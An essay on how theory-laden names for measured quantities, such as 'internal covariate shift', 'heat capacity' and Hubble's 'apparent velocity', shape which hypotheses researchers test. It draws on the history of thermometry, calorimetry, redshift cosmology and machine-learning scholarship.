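# How theory-laden names for measured quantities steer research in young technical fields

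## Measurement, interpretation and name: the distinctions the cases need

A theory-laden name for a measured quantity implies more about the quantity than the measurement has established. "Heat capacity" suggests a vessel with room for heat. "Fear conditioning" suggests that a rat that freezes at a tone is afraid. Researchers tend to choose such names early, when they can produce the number but can only guess what it means, and the guess goes into the name. A neutral name, such as "freezing time", describes only the procedure or its output. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have worried that a loaded name can steer research, meaning that it can affect which hypotheses people test, which ones they leave untested and which results they see as anomalies, but this effect is hard to demonstrate.

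A thermometer reading illustrates the differences between a procedure, an estimate, a target quantity, an interpretation and a name. The procedure is a fixed set of steps, here putting the bulb in the liquid, waiting, and reading the height of the mercury against a scale. The resulting number is an estimate if someone means it to approximate something else, the target quantity, which here is the temperature of the liquid. The two can differ, for example when someone reads the scale before the thermometer has reached the liquid's temperature. An interpretation is a claim about what the target quantity is, for instance that temperature reflects the motion of molecules. The name is what people call the output. They could call it "column height", "temperature" or "molecular agitation", and each of these names commits them to more than the one before.

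"Measured quantity" means whatever a stated procedure returns. This is usually a number, but in machine learning it may be a subgraph, meaning a selected part of a neural network, or a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes between input and output. These outputs raise the same problem as numbers do, because somebody still ran a fixed procedure and named the result.

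For the purposes of naming, a technical field is young when its instruments work but nobody has a settled theory of what they measure, largely regardless of its age. Thermometry was young in this sense for a long time. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) recount its history in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. People started from the sense of touch and found that the expansion of mercury roughly agreed with it. They then found that mercury behaved more regularly than touch did, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The readings were reproducible, but what they measured remained an open question until the kinetic theory explained why expansion and heat go together. By then, touch was no longer the standard for judging what is hot.

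The problem takes a different form in machine learning, because the instruments are often themselves trained. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers calibrated by learned models. Both pass the usual checks of predictive accuracy, yet they disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. A physicist would treat that as a failure of measurement, not as noise. The usual checks miss it because they test only predictive accuracy, and many different mappings from observations to numbers can be about equally accurate. With a learned instrument, then, nobody has fixed in advance what the output measures, and a name that sounds certain can hide this.

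### What philosophers and psychologists already had

The phrase "theory-laden" comes from arguments about observation. Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that prior knowledge of a thing shapes how it is observed, and Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that what people see depends partly on what earlier experience has taught them to see. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) compares the two passages and finds both rather vague. Wikipedia's *Theory-ladenness* traces the idea, at least implicitly, to Pierre Duhem fifty years earlier. But a thesis about all observation cannot settle much about one particular name. *Terminal obsession*, a defence of empiricism, holds that inquirers can "wind back" from a theoretical term and so control or remove its influence. If that is right, researchers can avoid any particular theory-laden name, even if they cannot avoid theory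 altogether.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, proposed the strictest remedy in 1927. He had produced pressures so high that every known gauge broke down, so he had to establish new measures to know what pressures he had reached. He concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a position that philosophers call operationalism. He thought that, strictly, each set of operations should have its own name. On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are two concepts, and the practical justification for using one word is that the results agree where both methods work. According to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, psychologists were far more enthusiastic about the idea than the physicists Bridgman wrote for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly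 regard it as extreme. One problem is that an operation can leave out part of what a researcher means by a concept. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, a psychologist who studies hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept "hours since feeding" as equivalent, because elapsed time doesn't reflect how much energy the animal has spent.

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, made a finer distinction between two kinds of concept. An intervening variable only groups observations together. Electrical resistance is an example, because a wire's resistance tells us only how much current will flow at a given voltage. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is something assumed to exist that nobody has directly observed. It has "surplus meaning", a term they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, because it implies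 more than the observations that support it.

An equation that follows from a theory does not prove the theory. If a gas consists of small colliding particles, then with some simplifying assumptions, pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature (PV = K), but the existence of particles cannot be derived from PV = K. MacCorquodale and Meehl make the same point about "habit strength", which the psychologist Clark Hull wrote as a function of four observables, among them the number of rewards and the delay before each. Habit strength exists in a trivial sense if it means only that function and the equation fits, but if it means a state of the nervous system, the claim that it exists can be false even when the equation fits perfectly.

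People can slide from one meaning to the other without saying so. Psychoanalysts could introduce "libido" as a general term for sexual needs, then later describe it as flowing, backing up behind dams and turning into anxiety. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that nobody had stated the hydraulic properties as hypotheses, and that the nervous system contains no pipes. They did not object to unobservable things as such.

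Construct validity is the corresponding question for tests, namely how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a "test X" whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester reports only this correlation, it makes no sense to ask for a rival interpretation, because the tester has not yet interpreted the score. Once the tester writes that X measures anxiety proneness, other interpretations become possible. X might instead measure academic aspiration, in which case a threat to the students' money should give different results. In the imagined follow-up studies, X correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims. The weak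 correlations with class and vocational aims make academic aspiration look unlikely.

The name "anxiety proneness" brought surplus meaning with it, but it also prompted every interesting test in the example, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants all names neutral. A tester who had kept the name "test X" would have had no reason to threaten anyone with losing money. A theory-laden name becomes a problem when researchers don't run the tests it suggests. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, thinks this has happened a lot: few researchers quantify construct validity in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

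### The complaint inside AI

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, reprints the central passage, in which McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott recommends that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead, and then see whether anyone will believe that it implements some part of understanding.

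*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes a second version of the test. Programs of the period stored facts as links between labelled nodes, such as HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND. Replacing the second label with a meaningless symbol gives HAPPINESS is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The program runs exactly as before, so the reader had supplied whatever meaning the statement lost.

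This renaming tests where conviction comes from. It does not show that the original name was wrong, since G0034 might really implement some part of understanding. A mercury column called G0034 would also look unimpressive until somebody presented the melting points. The renaming makes the researcher produce comparable evidence.

Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Researchers named several benchmarks after the skill they hoped to test, such as "reading comprehension" or "language understanding". When a system beat the human score, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell also suspects that such shorthand shapes how experts think about their own systems. This is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it consists of quotations, which can't show that a label changed anyone's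 reasoning without an experiment.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, identified three kinds of misused language in their field. A suggestive definition gives a technical term everyday connotations that no argument has justified, as with techniques called "curiosity" and "fear". They deliberately included their own work in the criticism; Lipton helped develop "fear". An overloaded term has a precise technical meaning but comes to be used more loosely. "Deconvolution" meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, until deep-learning researchers began to use it for a type of network layer that does something else. A suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's phrase, has several meanings, so two papers on "interpretability" can seem to discuss the same property when they are about different ones.

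Lipton and Steinhardt think suggestive terms are hard to undo because, once such a term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. They also describe how loose writing could steer research, by leading researchers to neglect questions they wrongly presume to be resolved, though they offer this as advice to authors. They would still rather see an idea shared in writing that breaks their rules than not shared at all.

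McDermott ended his paper with the guess that people in other fields would turn out, on inspection, to have equally bad faults. To check that guess against a particular name, one has to ask:

1. What did the researchers measure, and by what procedure?
2. What does the name imply beyond that?
3. Which hypotheses did people test early, and which late?
4. What became of the name?

### A worked example: internal covariate shift

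Training a deep network means adjusting its parameters in many small steps. Each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input, so every adjustment lower down changes what the layers above receive. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, named this change in distribution "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training. Their remedy was to standardise each activation x over the small batch of examples in use at that step:

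x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x over the batch, ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable, and γ and β are learned parameters that let the network rescale the result. With this normalization, a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

The headline measurements were of training speed and accuracy. The name added a causal explanation, which appears in the paper's subtitle as faster training "by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift". Lipton and Steinhardt object that the paper never specifies which measure of difference between distributions would quantify the shift. They add that the phrase overloads an older term, since "covariate shift" already meant a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged.

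Other researchers took the name to identify a real problem. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and offers another normalization technique to address it. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a paper that calls the problem well known. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) describes the covariate-shift account as the most widespread idea about why the method works but, following Lipton and Steinhardt, notes that nobody had rigorously shown it.

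Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, trained a standard image network with and without batch normalization and found only a marginal difference in how stable the layer inputs were. They then reintroduced the shift by adding random noise after each normalization layer and changing the noise distribution at every step, so that the layers above never received stable inputs. The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one. It also trained better than the unnormalized network, even though its layer inputs were less stable. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

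Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of the shift that is closer to what training does. The gradient of a layer gives the direction and size of its next adjustment. They computed this gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers (G and G′) and defined the shift as the length of the difference, ‖G − G′‖. Batch normalization often increased this shift. In a 25-layer linear network without normalization, the shift was almost zero throughout training. With normalization, the two gradients were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better. They propose that batch normalization helps by making the loss landscape smoother, so that a gradient remains reliable over a longer step.

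This is strong evidence against the explanation in the name "internal covariate shift", but it doesn't quite refute it. Because the 2015 definition never specified how to measure the shift, a defender can still answer that neither measurement captures the shift that matters. The name "batch normalization" avoids this problem because it describes what the procedure does. Santurkar and colleagues kept using it while rejecting the explanation of why the procedure works.

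This test came three years after the name. Missing tools don't explain the delay well, since adding noise and comparing gradients required nothing exotic in 2015. The name may have contributed, but people also believed the theory, and researchers who believe a theory will work on its hypotheses first and get to the rivals late, whatever anyone calls the quantity. If Ioffe and Szegedy had made the same argument about "effect B", others might well have built the same follow-up methods to remove it. Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest that people seem to excuse weak arguments when results are strong, and that users of a method that works have little reason to ask why.

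A late test does not by itself show that a name steered research, because the theory behind the name could also explain the delay. Separating the two requires cases where one changes and the other stays the same. If two groups held the same theory under different names, or one group changed the name but not its beliefs, the order of their tests would be evidence about the name's effect. The strongest evidence would come from a field that has given up the theory but kept the name. If its researchers still leave the same hypotheses untested despite having the tools to test them, the name becomes a serious candidate explanation.

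## Heat capacity: a name read literally

Heat capacity is the amount of heat it takes to warm a body by one degree. The term dates from the later eighteenth century, when many chemists thought of heat as something a body holds, and it stayed in use after physicists dropped that theory. Some of those chemists took the word "capacity" literally. They treated the body as a vessel and tried to calculate absolute zero, the temperature at which the vessel would be empty. Their answers were wrong by hundreds or thousands of degrees.

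### What Black measured

Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow and then Edinburgh, started from a puzzle in Herman Boerhaave's textbook, which described how Daniel Fahrenheit had mixed mercury with water. Black explains the result with round numbers in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry delivered in the University of Edinburgh* (1803). Water at 100° mixed with an equal volume of water at 150° settles at 125°. If the warmer liquid is mercury, the mixture settles at only 120°. The mercury has cooled by 30° and the water has warmed by only 20°, yet the water has gained all the heat the mercury lost. A volume of mercury therefore needs two-thirds as much heat per degree as the same volume of water. (The modern figure is about 0.45.) Chemists had expected it to need 13 or 14 times as much, because mercury is that much denser.

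Black's other quantity was the heat that ice absorbs while it melts. He rejected the common opinion that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to become water. If that were true, he argued, snow would vanish within minutes of a thaw and cause terrible floods, whereas it actually lies for weeks. Guerlac's *Black, Joseph* dates Black's first measurement to December 1761. In a large hall, he compared how long nearly freezing water took to warm by a degree with how long the same weight of ice took to melt. He also put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F and ended up with water just ready to freeze. The warm water had lost 144 degrees, and the ice had melted without getting any warmer. The heat of melting was therefore about 144 °F in the units of the time, which is almost exactly the modern value, though later writers often used 140.

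Black said that mercury has "less capacity for the matter of heat" than water, and added "if I may be allowed to use this expression". He called the heat absorbed in melting and boiling "latent", meaning concealed. Both names suggest a substance that bodies take in. According to Guerlac, Black leaned towards the theory that heat is a fluid, but his discoveries did not depend on it, and he told his students to study the facts. Guerlac also warns that John Robison, who assembled the *Lectures* from sparse notes after Black's death, may have supplied some of the language, so the apology for "capacity" may not be Black's own.

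Other names for heat capacity were available. Kopp's *Investigations of the Specific Heat of Solid Bodies* (1864) credits the Swedish physicist Johan Wilcke with "specific heat" and the physician Adair Crawford with both "comparative heat" and "capacity". Henry Cavendish began his own heat experiments around 1764, according to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*. In 1783 he explained that he avoided Black's term "latent heat" because it presupposed a matter of heat, and he thought heat was more probably a motion of particles.

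### Irvine's doctrine

As Black's pupil and assistant, William Irvine had measured the specific heats of various substances. By 1775 he was lecturing at Glasgow on a theory of his own. According to Donovan in *Crawford, Adair*, Black assumed that a body absorbs heat by a chemical process, whereas Irvine thought that bodies physically contain heat and have varying amounts of room for it.

The chemist John Dalton later drew the idea as a row of cylinders with unequal bases, in *Plate 1*, of his 1808 textbook. The liquid in a cylinder stands for heat, its height for temperature, and the area of the base for capacity. An empty cylinder is a body at absolute zero. Irvine's argument then runs as follows:

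1. A body's total heat H is its capacity C times its temperature T, counted from absolute zero: H = C × T.
2. Water has a larger capacity than ice, so melting widens the cylinder.
3. The level would then fall unless more liquid came in. To keep T the same, the melting ice must take in (C of water − C of ice) × T.
4. This intake is the latent heat L that Black measured. Therefore (C of water − C of ice) × T = L.

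On this account the heat has spread out in a wider vessel and is not hidden, so Dalton called the term "latent heat" improper. Black's two names, read literally, thus suggest different theories. "Latent" fits the rival view, held by Antoine Lavoisier among others, that some of the heat fluid, or caloric, combines with a body and stops affecting the thermometer.

Irvine's argument also applied to chemistry. If the products of a fire have less capacity for heat than the fuel and air had, the temperature rises and the surroundings get hot. Crawford published the first account of the theory in 1779 and used it to explain why animals are warm. He thought the air they inhale has a greater capacity than the air they exhale, so the heat that the exhaled air cannot hold stays in the body.

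Step 4 appealed to anyone with a thermometer because it contains only one unknown. If water has a capacity of 1 and the latent heat is 140 °F, a capacity of 0.9 for ice gives T = 140 / 0.1, which puts absolute zero 1,400 °F below freezing. A capacity of 0.8 gives 700 °F. The chemist Johan Gadolin used 0.9. Irvine's own result was −900 °F, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, and this would follow from a capacity for ice of about 0.85. Dalton used 0.9 and a latent heat of 150° on his own revised scale, which gave 1,500°, but he distrusted the result because nobody had measured the capacity of ice accurately enough.

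He was right to distrust it. The modern value for ice is about 0.5, and with a latent heat of 143.5 °F this puts absolute zero 287 °F below freezing, at −255 °F. Scientific American's *Racing toward Absolute Zero* gives the true figure as −459.67 °F, or 492 °F below freezing. An incorrect value of 0.71 for ice would have given almost exactly that result. Better measurements would have moved the answer from much too cold to much too warm.

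### The zeros that did not agree

One reaction can't reveal an error of this kind, but several can. There is only one absolute zero, so if Irvine was right, every reaction that gives out heat should lead to the same temperature:

heat given out = (total capacity before − total capacity after) × T

Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace began relevant experiments in 1782 and reported them in their 1783 memoir on heat. Their calorimeter was a chamber surrounded by ice. They put a hot body or a reacting mixture inside and weighed the water that ran out, which let them measure heat by the amount of ice melted, without relying on a thermometer's scale. Black had thought of using ice this way in 1764 but never built the instrument. The table gives some of the zeros that chemists obtained, or that Dalton later calculated from their data.

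| Process | Data from | Calculated zero, °F below freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Melting ice | Irvine | about 930 |
| Sulphuric acid and water, 4 to 3 | Lavoisier and Laplace | 7,292 |
| Sulphuric acid and water, 4 to 5 | Lavoisier and Laplace | 2,630 |
| Sulphuric acid and water, six proportions | Gadolin | 1,510 to 3,230 |
| Sulphuric acid and water, three proportions | Dalton | 4,150 to 6,400 |
| Quicklime and water | Dalton | 4,260 |
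| Nitric acid and lime | Dalton | 11,000 |
| Burning hydrogen, with Crawford's capacities | Crawford and others | 1,290 |
| Burning hydrogen, with Dalton's capacities | Dalton and others | 5,400 |

Even the same two liquids gave different values for absolute zero when mixed in different proportions. Lavoisier and Laplace got a worse result with nitric acid and lime. Based on the capacities of the ingredients, the mixture's capacity should have been 0.618 if nothing changed, but Lavoisier and Laplace measured 0.619. Capacity had risen very slightly, though the mixture had warmed by about 180 °F. With these figures, Irvine's equation places absolute zero more than 100,000 degrees *above* room temperature. Donovan reports that they concluded that nobody could establish a reliable figure for absolute zero and that the theory remained a very doubtful hypothesis.

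I think "doubtful" was about as far as the evidence went in 1783.

The equation divides by a small difference between two large quantities, so a slight error in a capacity moves the zero by thousands of degrees. In Dalton's calculation for quicklime, three pounds of lime at 0.30 and one pound of water at 1 have a total capacity of 1.9. The four pounds of slaked lime they form, at 0.40, have 1.6. The reaction gives out enough heat to warm the slaked lime by 800°, or 1,280 in the same units. Dividing this by the difference of 0.3 gives roughly Dalton's figure of 4,260 °F below freezing. But Lavoisier and Crawford had both measured lime at 0.22. With their value, the difference shrinks to 0.06 and the zero drops to about 21,300 °F below freezing. A defender of Irvine could blame the spread in results on the measurements.

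In *A New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), Dalton held that caloric is an elastic fluid which other bodies attract. He averaged ten results to put absolute zero about 6,000 °F below freezing, but the results were not all independent. For charcoal, ether and oil, he had assumed a value for absolute zero, calculated how much ice the burning should melt, and found tolerable agreement with experiment. He then counted the assumed values among the ten results he averaged.

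A very distant zero also made the doctrine harder to test. Irvine's followers explained the heat of friction by saying that rubbing or hammering compresses a body and reduces its heat capacity. Count Rumford, who had bored cannon and measured the heat, found no reduction in the specific heat of the metal shavings. Dalton replied that the whole cannon had lost capacity, but too little to notice. A rise of 70° would require a loss of about 5 per cent if absolute zero were 1,400° away, but only about 1 per cent if it were 6,000° away. Humphry Davy's 1799 objection, quoted in the NYU notes, was harder to answer this way. He reported melting two pieces of ice by rubbing them together. Water has a greater heat capacity than ice, so friction had increased the capacity in this case, although the explanation required a decrease.

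Measurements of gases settled the matter. Crawford had given hydrogen a capacity of 21.4 and oxygen 4.75, from experiments that depended on differences of a tenth or two of a degree. On those figures, a pound of hydrogen and seven pounds of oxygen have a total capacity of about 55, and the eight pounds of water they form have only 8, the kind of fall that Irvine's theory required. The modern values are about 3.4 for hydrogen and 0.22 for oxygen. In the correct proportion of one to eight, the gases have a total capacity of about 5 and the water has 9. Capacity rises, so by Irvine's reasoning burning hydrogen should cool its surroundings. Donovan credits François Delaroche and J. E. Bérard, who measured the specific heats of gases in 1812, with finally making the theory untenable.

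### The word and the theory

The word "capacity" may well have made Irvine's reading easier to think of and to teach, but it is harder to show that it did more than express a theory people already held. Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek had believed that a cubic foot of gold, of air or of feathers contains the same quantity of heat, so people thought of heat as something bodies contain before Black used the term. Black and Irvine then used the same word, for a time in the same laboratory, and drew different conclusions from it. Dalton still used his cylinders in a section with the more neutral heading "On Specific Heat". Cavendish avoided the loaded language, but he also held a different theory, so his example cannot separate the influence of the language from that of the theory.

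The name did not obviously delay the tests either. Crawford was measuring gases by 1777, two years after Irvine had a full theory, and Lavoisier and Laplace were doing their own experiments in 1782. The long delay came between 1783 and 1812, and poor instruments explain most of it. Crawford's value for oxygen, for example, was about twenty times too high. Deference may explain some of the rest, since Dalton admitted to being "overawed by the authority of Crawford".

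Reading the name literally even had an advantage, because it turned the surplus meaning of "capacity" into an equation with numbers in it. The rival theory of combined caloric had no such equation. According to the NYU notes, its supporters could not measure how much latent caloric a body held, or how much became latent or free in a given process. Yet it lasted longer than the literal reading. In *Recherches sur quelques points importants de la Théorie de la Chaleur* (1819), Petit and Dulong describe a version of it as still almost generally accepted in France, and are astonished that nobody had examined it more strictly. They dismiss Irvine's principle in a sentence, as contrary to too many facts.

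### How the word survived

Petit and Dulong went on using "capacity" after rejecting Irvine's theory. They multiplied the specific heat of each of thirteen elements by the relative weight of its atoms and got nearly the same number: 0.383 for bismuth, 0.370 for gold, 0.378 for sulphur. They concluded that "the atoms of all simple bodies have exactly the same capacity for heat". The law relies only on the measured heat per degree, not on whether heat is a fluid, a motion or something else.

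Thermodynamics then removed the vessel. James Joule argued that heat and work are interconvertible, so a body can warm up without anyone adding heat to it, and physicists came to use "heat" for energy that passes between bodies because of a difference in temperature. A body contains energy, but it doesn't contain a definite amount of heat. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave absolute temperature a definition that owes nothing to a body's contents. An ideal reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at T₂, and the temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heats:

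T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Heat capacity came to mean the small quantity of heat supplied divided by the rise in temperature it produces, C = δQ / dT, under stated conditions. Air that is free to expand, for example, needs about 40 per cent more heat per degree than air in a sealed rigid box, because some of the energy goes into pushing back the surroundings. A vessel's capacity, by contrast, does not depend on how it is filled. Irvine's first step also fails because all specific heats vanish at absolute zero, as the encyclopedia article *Absolute zero* explains, so multiplying a body's capacity at room temperature by T does not give its total energy.

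The old word does little harm now because physicists learn it with this definition, which rules out Irvine's inference. Black's mixing experiment still gives a correct ratio, and the tables needed better numbers but no new heading. "Latent heat" survived in the same way. It now means the energy that goes into rearranging molecules when ice melts or water boils, and physicists use the term without supposing that any heat is hidden in the water.

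## Redshift: keeping "apparent velocity" apart from motion

A galaxy has a redshift when the lines in its spectrum lie at longer wavelengths than the same lines do on Earth. Astronomers now explain the redshifts of distant galaxies by the expansion of the universe. Edwin Hubble had shown that redshift increases with distance. In the 1930s he gave redshift in kilometres per second but called it an "apparent" velocity because he was not sure that the galaxies were moving. Irvine's followers, by contrast, had taken the name "heat capacity" literally and calculated from it.

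### From a spectrum to a velocity

A spectrograph spreads light out by wavelength. Atoms in the outer layers of stars absorb particular wavelengths, which leaves dark lines in the spectrum. Astronomers photograph the light of a lamp alongside it to see how far the lines have moved. If a line with a normal wavelength λ appears at λ + Δλ, the redshift is the fraction

z = Δλ / λ

This fraction is the same for every line in a galaxy's spectrum. At z = 0.065, for example, a calcium line that normally lies at 393 nanometres appears at 419.

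Astronomers already knew of much smaller shifts in starlight and explained them by the Doppler effect, in which waves from a receding source arrive stretched. At speeds well below the speed of light c, a redshift z corresponds to a velocity v = cz, so a redshift of 0.065 gives about 19,500 km/s. Multiplying by c only changes the unit, but calling the result a velocity implies that motion caused the shift.

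In 1912, Vesto Slipher, at Lowell Observatory in Arizona, made the first such measurement of a spiral nebula, as astronomers then called spiral galaxies. The Andromeda nebula's spectral lines were shifted towards the blue, which meant that it was approaching at about 300 km/s. Slipher wondered whether something other than motion might have caused the shift, but knew of no other interpretation. *Slipher's Redshifts as Support for de Sitter's Model* (2013) quotes his conclusion that spirals probably move faster than stars as a class.

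By 1917 he had published shifts for 25 nebulae, 21 of them towards the red, but he still did not claim a general recession. According to the Royal Observatory Edinburgh, he had found that allowing for the Sun's motion removed much of the average redshift, although what remained was eight standard errors above zero.

*A Relation Between Distance and Radial Velocity Among Extra-Galactic Nebulae* (Hubble, 1929) added distances to the velocity measurements. Hubble had velocities for 46 nebulae, many measured by Slipher, and estimated distances for 24 of them, mostly from the brightness of individual stars in them. Velocity rose roughly in proportion to distance, by about 500 km/s per million parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). The modern figure is around 70 km/s. Hubble's was too high largely because his distances were much too short.

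### Hubble's adjective

The 1929 paper shows little of the later caution. Its title refers to "radial velocity", the table lists "measured velocities", and the phrase "apparent radial velocities" occurs only once. Assis, Neves and Soares (2008) point out in *Hubble's Cosmology* that Hubble had measured shifts, not velocities.

Two years later he and his colleague Milton Humason had 40 new velocities and had extended the relation to about eighteen times the distance. In *The Velocity-Distance Relation Among Extra-Galactic Nebulae*, Hubble and Humason (1931) explain that they observed redshifts and apparent brightnesses, and that the velocity scale is incidental. They use "velocity" to mean "apparent" velocity, "without prejudice as to its ultimate significance".

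Hubble and Humason applied the same caution when they corrected the brightness of nebulae. A redshift makes a nebula look fainter because each photon, or packet of light, arrives with less energy. If the nebula is also receding, the photons arrive less often, which dims it again by about the same factor. Hubble and Humason corrected for the first effect but left out the second, which depended on interpreting the redshift as motion. For their largest redshift, the second effect came to only about 7 per cent. They added that counts of fainter nebulae might eventually show whether it was real.

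In 1931 Hubble also wrote to Willem de Sitter, the Dutch astronomer whose model of the universe he had mentioned in 1929. *Lemaitre's Big Bang* (2015) quotes the letter, in which Hubble explained that he used "apparent velocities" to emphasize the empirical side of the correlation, and that its interpretation "should be left to you and the very few others who are competent".

The background to this modesty was a dispute over credit. *Georges Lemaitre and the Foundations of Big Bang Cosmology* (2020) recounts that in August 1930 Hubble angrily rebuked de Sitter for not crediting Mount Wilson, Hubble's observatory, with the velocity-distance relation. He also complained that de Sitter had used the observatory's data before its own astronomers could work out what the data meant for cosmology. Separating the correlation from its interpretation was good scientific practice, but it also marked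 the correlation as Mount Wilson's work.

### What could redden the light

On the expanding-universe account, distances between galaxies grow while light travels between them, and the light's wavelength grows in the same proportion. If distances have increased by 10 per cent since the light was emitted, the redshift, z, is 0.1. Alexander Friedmann found expanding solutions to Einstein's equations in 1922, and Georges Lemaître used such a solution to explain the redshifts of the nebulae in 1927.

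Hubble himself suggested in 1929 that the explanation might be the "de Sitter effect". De Sitter's 1917 model contained no matter and had a static geometry, yet it predicted redshifts, both because distant clocks, including vibrating atoms, would appear to run slow and because any particles placed in it would scatter. In a letter of December 1920 in the Einstein Papers, de Sitter cited an average of +631 km/s for the measured nebulae, leaving out the two brightest, as evidence that the apparent repulsion in his model was real. But the slowing of clocks gives a shift that increases with the square of the distance. Hubble had called his straight line a first approximation over a limited range, which left room for a curve further out, but the 1931 data showed that the line stayed straight.

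Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer in California, proposed in August 1929 that light loses energy on its journey. A photon's energy multiplied by its wavelength is constant, so a photon that loses energy becomes redder. If it loses the same fraction over each stretch of its path, then

1 + z = e^(HD/c)

where D is the distance and H is the constant in Hubble's relation. For small redshifts this is almost a straight line, so Hubble's plot could not rule it out. Zwicky's favoured mechanism was a gravitational "drag" on the photons. *Expanding Earth and Static Universe* (2015) lists his proposal first among the alternatives to expansion put forward between 1929 and 1937, many of which belong to the family later known as "tired light". They shared a weakness. As *Tests for the Expansion of the Universe* (2015) explains, ordinary scattering would blur distant galaxies and shift some wavelengths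 more than others, and astronomers observe neither.

Expansion also had a serious problem. At 500 km/s per million parsecs, galaxies moving at constant speed would have reached their present distances in only about two billion years, less than the age of the Earth estimated from radioactivity. *Redshifts versus paradigm shifts* (2019) describes the interpretation as far from settled at the time and mentions one more rival, Edward Milne's theory that the galaxies are flying outwards into space that already exists.

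### Tolman's test

In 1930 Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, found a way to tell expansion from energy loss using surface brightness, the amount of light received from each small patch of a galaxy's image. In flat space without a redshift, surface brightness does not depend on distance, because when a galaxy is twice as far away, we receive a quarter of the light from a quarter of the area of sky.

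Energy loss in a static universe dims each patch by one factor of 1 + z. Expansion adds another factor because the photons arrive less often. It adds two more because the galaxy was closer when the light set out, so its image is larger in both directions and the light is spread more thinly. At z = 0.1 the dimming works out as follows:

| Source of dimming | Energy loss, static universe | Expansion |
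|---|---|---|
| Less energy per photon | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Photons arrive less often | 1 | 1.1 |
| Light spread over a larger image | 1 | 1.21 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 |

Hubble and Tolman (1935), in *Two Methods of Investigating the Nature of the Nebular Red-Shift*, worked out how to apply this to photographs. They said they had an open mind about the cause and kept the phrase "apparent" velocity, though they thought any cause other than recession would probably require new physics. The easiest thing to measure was the overall size of a nebula's image at a fixed exposure, but both theories predicted the same relation between that size and the nebula's total brightness. To distinguish the theories, an observer had to measure the brightness at the centre of the image, and at useful redshifts the images were too small compared with the grain of the plate.

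Their other method was to count nebulae down to successively fainter limits. A static universe could roughly match the counts if nebulae were fairly hot and space absorbed no light. Matching them with an expanding universe required those assumptions and also a surprisingly strong curvature of space. Hubble and Tolman rightly called this conclusion tentative, since their corrections for plate quality alone were large enough to change it.

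Hubble then began to favour a static universe. In his 1936 lectures, published in 1937, he recommended "parallel working hypotheses", as the chapter *Possible Interpretations of Red-Shifts* records, but he found the expanding universe suspiciously young and small. By his figures, existing telescopes could already explore perhaps a quarter of it. Assis and colleagues, who are critical of the big bang, quote a 1942 statement in which he still described a choice between a small, finite universe and a vast one that involved a new principle of nature.

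Lubin and Sandage, in *The Tolman Surface Brightness Test for the Reality of the Expansion* (2001), trace Hubble's doubts about expansion to a mistake in the theory he used. He assumed that distance is strictly proportional to redshift even at high redshifts, which the modern equations do not support. When he added the second dimming factor, his data no longer fit this relation, and he took the mismatch as evidence against expansion. His careful use of "apparent" did not prevent this error, because the mistaken assumption was in an equation.

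Lubin and Sandage ran the surface-brightness test with the Hubble Space Telescope, following ground-based versions in 1991 and 1996. They compared 34 elliptical and similar galaxies in three remote clusters with nearby galaxies of the same true size. For the most distant cluster, at z = 0.92, expansion should dim the surface brightness by a factor of nearly 14, but they measured about 5.5. They attribute the gap to the galaxies having younger stars when the light left them, which should have made them brighter. Explaining the whole gap requires them to have been about 2.5 times brighter, and models of ageing stars allowed anything from about 1.8 to 4.7 times.

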